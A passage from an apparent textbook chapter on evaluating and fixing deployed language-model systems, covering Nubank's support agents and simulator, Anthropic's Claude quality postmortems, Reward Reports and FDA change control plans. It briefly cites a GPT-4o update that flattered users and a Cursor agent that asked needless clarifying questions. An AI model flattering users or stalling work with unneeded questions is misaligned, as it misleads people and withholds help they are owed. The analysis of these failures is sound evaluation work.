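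For the third step, the parts to check include more than the model. Cases from earlier sections illustrate six possibilities:

| Part at fault | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Run the same case with another model | Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about password security badly |
| Prompt | Remove or reword one instruction | Penda's tool asked for tests that its clinics could not perform |
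| Tools | Supply the correct information by hand | Anthropic's shop agent had no constant view of what its goods had cost |
| Interface | Watch people use the system | Penda's first tool gave advice only when clinicians asked for it |
| Workflow | Follow the output to the person who acts on it | Thai clinics at first referred every patient with an unreadable photograph |
| Objective | Compare the reward with what users need | Meta's reward for heart reactions made farewells more common |

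The best part to change is not always the one that caused the problem. In Thailand, the photographs caused the problem, but changing the referral rule spared patients unnecessary trips sooner than better lighting or a new model could have.

Several changes can also cause a failure together, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Adding each change separately to the old version may then not reproduce the failure. Removing each one separately from the new version, which researchers call ablation, can identify the changes responsible, because the failure disappears when any one of them is gone.

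The seventh step is more useful if the team writes down a prediction beforehand. If it predicts that a new prompt will cut needless transfers by 5 percentage points and the rate doesn't move, either the diagnosis or the offline test was wrong, and the team should find out which before it changes anything else.

Saved failures are useful for checking whether the same fault has returned, but they are a poor sample of live use. Results on OpenAI's difficult prompts, for example, correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common only about half the time. A fix may also work only for the exact wording of a saved case, so it helps to test it on a few variants that its writer hasn't seen.

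### How Nubank improves its agents

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, uses language-model agents to answer questions about cards, debts and credit limits. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank's staff change these agents. Each agent's prompt is divided into parts with separate version numbers, such as general instructions, step-by-step routines, reply templates and tool descriptions. In the fast loop, if a test shows that the agent forgot to verify an address, the team traces the omission to one part, corrects it and tests again. In the slow loop, the team uses live results, such as low satisfaction among one group of customers, to make larger changes, such as adding a routine or redesigning a tool. New versions first go to 1% to 5% of traffic.

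A problem caused by one part of a system can sometimes be fixed by changing another. With GPT-4.1, the agent looked up a customer's data before replying even if the prompt didn't require it, but with GPT-5 it did so only when told to. Replaying the case with the old model would have suggested that the new model was the cause, but adding one instruction to the prompt solved the problem.

Language models judge the offline conversations on criteria such as whether the agent checked the delivery data. Three analysts labelled examples, and an automatic procedure rewrote the judges' instructions until the judges agreed better with the analysts' majority. Gupta and colleagues report the judges' accuracy on four criteria, where it ranged from 73% to 89% on held-out examples. The 89% is based on about 27 conversations, so the judge got 24 right, while a judge that always gave the more common answer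 would have got 21 right. The published margin of ±0.00 reflects only the variation between repeated runs on the same conversations and excludes the variation from the choice of test conversations.

Nubank measures live results by self-service rate, the share of cases that customers resolve without a human, and by transactional net promoter score. The score comes from a survey after the conversation that asks whether the customer would recommend the service. It is the percentage of respondents who give high marks (promoters) minus the percentage who give low marks (detractors). If 18 of every 100 respondents changed from detractors to promoters, the score would rise by 36 points.

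Gupta and colleagues report live results for five agents, listed here from the smallest gap with human staff to the largest:

| Agent | Promoter score compared with human staff | Change in self-service rate | Change in promoter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card Management | −1.1 | +4.8 | +38.3 |
| Product Explainer | −6.2 | −1.5 | +12.3 |
| Credit Limit | −7.1 | +7.5 | +4.5 |
| Card Delivery | −10 | +29 | +37 |
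| Debt Management | −23.6 | +2.9 | +40 |

A company can raise an agent's promoter score by passing difficult or angry customers to human staff, but doing so lowers the self-service rate, so neither figure is very informative alone. The comparison with human staff is probably biased in the agents' favor, because customers often reach a human only after the agent has failed to help them.

Across versions of the Card Delivery agent, those with fewer offline failures had higher promoter scores. But the team had already used the offline scores to discard unpromising versions, and customers might have liked some of those. The relationship also differs from one agent to another. The Debt Management agent gained 40 points in promoter score while its offline failures fell by only 3.5 percentage points. The Credit Limit agent gained only 4.5 points, although two kinds of offline failure fell by 11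 and 15 percentage points. Because the judges differ between agents, a developer can use offline scores to choose between versions of one agent but not to forecast customer satisfaction.

### Screening candidates in simulation

Nubank later added a test with simulated customers between its offline tests and live release. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The team first states what a change should achieve and sets the criterion for success. It then runs the current version and each candidate through the simulator with the same settings, and the same judges score both. Candidates that meet the criterion become eligible for a live A/B test, and the team revises or reconsiders the others.

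Choosing the criterion before seeing the results prevents a team from judging a change by whichever score happened to improve. If a team checks five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false improvement, a useless change has a 23% chance of appearing to improve at least one.

The simulator, Snowglobe, plays the customer and also supplies invented results for the agent's tools, so a test cannot cancel anyone's card. Nubank used it to develop the Card Management agent, which replaced Card Delivery and handles a wider range of requests. Nubank judged each version by the share of conversations with an unnecessary transfer to a human. The first version scored 22.4%. Three revisions did worse, at 28.8%, 34.0% and 34.0%, and the last version reached 16.0% after the team revised its prompt using simulated examples. If each figure came from 250 conversations, the number simulated for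 each Card Delivery version, the improvement of 6.4 percentage points between the first and last versions has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so it could be due to chance. The two results of 34.0% are more clearly worse than the first version's.

The live A/B test compared Card Management with Card Delivery, an older agent with a narrower scope. Card Management's promoter score was 36.69 points higher (95% confidence interval 32.81 to 40.57), and its self-service rate was 4.90 percentage points higher (4.08 to 5.71). These are large gains for customers, but some of the gain may come from handling requests that Card Delivery had to pass on. The simulations compared versions of Card Management with one another, so the live result does not measure the value of the screening. A live test of the last version against the first would have separated the effect of screening from the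 effect of wider scope.

A second test was cleaner because it replaced the model within the same agent. The team screened 29 configurations of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. It chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which left 22.6% of conversations incomplete, compared with 37.6% for the existing model, GPT-5.2. But Qwen failed to retrieve a customer's status properly in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2, so the team improved its prompt before the live test. The self-service rate then rose by 8.82 percentage points (interval 7.95 to 9.69). The promoter score changed by −1.21 (interval −3.97 to 1.55), so satisfaction may have stayed the same or fallen slightly. The time within which 95% of replies began to arrive fell by 25%.

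The evidence that simulated scores track live ones comes from four deployed versions of Card Delivery, for which Alcobaça and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the judges' scores on simulated and real conversations. With only four versions, unrelated scores would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about 26% of the time. The simulator put one of the six pairs of versions in the wrong order, and a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. It did identify the best and worst versions, which a simpler simulator built from two prompted language models failed to do. Automated judges gave both sets of scores, so the comparison does not show that simulated scores predict customers' satisfaction.

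The simulated customers also wrote more than real ones, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19. This matches the earlier finding that simulated users volunteer information that people leave out. Two of the paper's 16 authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, and the others work for Nubank, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

Alcobaça and colleagues credit simulation with faster development, because the five versions of Card Management took 4.4 days each, while the ten versions of Card Delivery took 21.2 days each. But Card Management was the second agent and started from the prompts, tools and experience of the first, so it would probably have taken less time anyway. The simulator's clearest benefit is that it let the team reject bad candidates with little effort. It cannot find faults in the bank's real systems, because it makes up tool results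 instead of calling those systems.

### Faults that users noticed before the tests did

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August because it could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the software that runs the models.

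The first fault began on 5 August and at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread traffic between servers made this more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour on 31 August. The second fault inserted out-of-place characters, such as Thai in an English answer. The third sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. An older workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

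A small share of bad requests barely changes an average. Suppose the success rate is normally 80% and falls to 60% on the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. By the usual formula for an A/B test, detecting this would take nearly a million requests in each group. Individual users could still notice the fault because after one message had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted.

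Anthropic also says its evaluations missed the faults because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, because the symptoms differed between hardware platforms, and because privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company promised to use more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its live systems.

Seven months later users were right again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product around the model in March and April 2026:

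| Change | Made | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | Worse programming |

The earlier remedy would probably not have caught these, because they did not affect the API that other companies' programs use. Evaluating the model through that API would have shown nothing wrong.

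The changes went wrong for different reasons. Anthropic had measured the effect of lower effort and found slightly worse results with much shorter waits, but its tests could not determine whether users would prefer better results or shorter waits. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and it appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, which the company called a corner case. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, says he spends more time in such sessions than in fresh ones. Developers who rely on intuition to judge which situations are rare can leave a common one untested.

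The instruction to write shorter answers had passed weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The damage came from this line in combination with other changes to the prompt. This is evidence against Gupta and colleagues' view that a team can correct one step of a routine without retesting the whole prompt. Offline tests also helped engineers identify the line responsible, which they could not have learned from complaints because users knew only that the product had become worse.

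The delay damaged some users' trust. Fortune (2026) reports that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that some still doubted the problems were over. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's main prompt, to have more of its staff use the public version, and to release more gradually any changes that might reduce quality.

### Reward Reports

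*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers record what they expect of a system when they release it, and update the record as they learn more. The record is called a reward report because it centres on the reward, or whatever else the developer is optimising. The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve through feedback from its users.

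| Section | What the developer records | BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, the dates, and whom to contact | Meta, from August 2022 |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, and known failures | Better and safer conversation; possible measures include conversation length and the ratio of negative to positive feedback |
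| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can contest a decision | Who has a say in the design, and who can veto public operation |
| Implementation | How the reward works, where data come from, and when retraining happens | A language model with 175 billion parameters, user feedback on poor replies, and a retraining schedule |
| Evaluation | Offline results, and how far they apply to live use | Tests by paid workers before release, compared with conversations afterwards |
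| System maintenance | When to revise the report, what triggers an early revision, and a log of changes | Which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline |

The second section separates measures that the reward includes from measures that someone should watch because the reward leaves them out. For Cursor's agent, one measure left out of the reward was the share of responses with an edit. A drop in that share revealed that the agent was asking too many clarifying questions. In the last section, the developer chooses in advance which results will lead to a review, which makes it harder to dismiss a bad result later.

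Model cards, an older form of documentation, describe how one model performs at one time, often with separate results for different groups of people. The best-known example covers a model that detects smiles in photographs and compares the model's errors by age, gender and race. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) argues that a card for every model inside BlenderBot 3 would not explain the chatbot's behaviour, because the models depend on one another and on users' feedback. The log of changes in a Reward Report is meant to record why the developer made a change and what result would have shown it to be a mistake, which a new model card for each version would not do.

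Mehta and colleagues, who include one of the inventors of the Reward Report, point out that it does not track a system's performance on key measures over time. They suggest combining it with standard benchmarks and a way to sort users' comments. A Reward Report also would not have supplied the missing sycophancy test for GPT-4o, but it might have led somebody at OpenAI to write down flattery as a known risk of rewarding thumbs-up ratings and ask how the company would detect it.

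Reward Reports seem to have been little used. The published examples cover BlenderBot 3, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project, and the framework's creators wrote them, with help from Meta's staff for BlenderBot 3. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, wanted regulators to use the reports for outside oversight of safety-critical systems. But Lambert, in *Deep RL Course documentation*, writes that companies are largely unregulated, so "the burden of documentation falls on the public", and he invites volunteers to write reports on GitHub. Volunteers can describe a system from outside, but they cannot know why a company changed its reward, which is the information the format was designed to capture.

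### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulation gives companies a reason to write down planned changes before release. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device may need new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration before making a significant change to it. In 2022 Congress allowed the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again each time.

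Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the company intends to make. The second is a protocol for making them, covering data, retraining, tests and their acceptance criteria, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another. If a change fails its test, the company must not release it under the plan.

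For example, the maker of an eye-screening system might plan to retrain it for a new camera. The protocol could require 500 patients photographed with that camera, at least 90% sensitivity, and no loss of accuracy with the old camera. The company would then have settled the fourth, fifth and sixth steps of the procedure before it has a result it would like to defend.

A plan works best for changes that a company can foresee. It would not cover a new use for the device, such as detecting a different disease, and it cannot specify how to fix a fault nobody has discovered. A plan for Google's retinopathy system could have covered changes to the image-quality threshold, but not the queue of patients waiting since 6 a.m., because the queue was not a property of the device. The tests in a plan can also become outdated as the patient population changes, so a company needs live monitoring to know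 whether they still apply.

### Whether benchmarks or live evidence should lead

One reason to rely first on benchmarks and other offline tests is that they are repeatable. A team can run two versions on the same thousand cases, remove one line of a prompt and attribute the difference to that line. In live use, the effects of overlapping changes are hard to separate, as Anthropic found twice. Offline tests also protect users from bad changes. If Nubank had tried its three worse revisions on customers, some of them would have had a worse experience.

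The argument for offline testing is stronger when harms are rare and severe. If a bank's agent cancels the wrong customer's card once in 100,000 conversations, a staged release of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. An offline test can recreate the circumstances hundreds of times in an afternoon. The test can be useful even if its failure rate is unrealistic, since tests that exaggerate a problem have sometimes still ranked models correctly.

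People who favor relying mainly on live evidence can reply that offline tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Anthropic's evaluations covered many programming tasks but missed the forgetting that users encountered in their sessions every day. Running the same tests more often would not have helped. Scores on a fixed test can also improve because a system has learned the test's peculiarities, particularly when the judges are wrong in a quarter of cases. Live evidence reflects the interface, the workflow and users' priorities, and only users could show that they would rather wait for a better answer.

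Live evidence can mislead as well, even in a randomised test. Customers may reward flattery, and a company can improve its satisfaction scores by sending unhappy people elsewhere. By the time live results reveal a serious failure, it has already happened to someone. The strongest argument against relying on them is therefore about severe harm, while the strongest argument against benchmarks is about relevance. These objections apply to different decisions, so neither source of evidence has to lead everywhere:

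| Decision | What should lead | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What to work on next | Live evidence | It shows which failures users meet, including unforeseen ones |
| Which of many candidates to try on users | Offline tests | They are cheap, and a wrong choice harms nobody |
| Whether a severe risk should block a release | Offline tests | Waiting for live cases means waiting for victims |
| How to trade speed, cost and quality | Live experiments | The answer depends on what users prefer |
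| Whether to keep a change | Live experiments, within offline safety limits | A good test score may not help anyone |
| Whether to keep using a test | Live evidence | A test that repeatedly predicts the wrong direction needs replacing |

Good live results should not override a failed safety test, because a small release is very unlikely to reveal the harm the test was built to find. Encouraging live results can be persuasive, as OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o shows.

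When a change is easy to undo, user complaints can justify reversing it with less proof than a new feature would need. Claude Code's lower default effort stayed in place for 34 days while users objected. Restoring the old setting for a random half of users would have made the tool somewhat slower for them, but it could have shown much sooner whether the lower setting was the problem. A team should reserve quick reversals for changes that are recent, easy to undo and plausibly connected to what users describe, because any change annoys somebody and reversing everything that attracts complaints would make improvement impossible.
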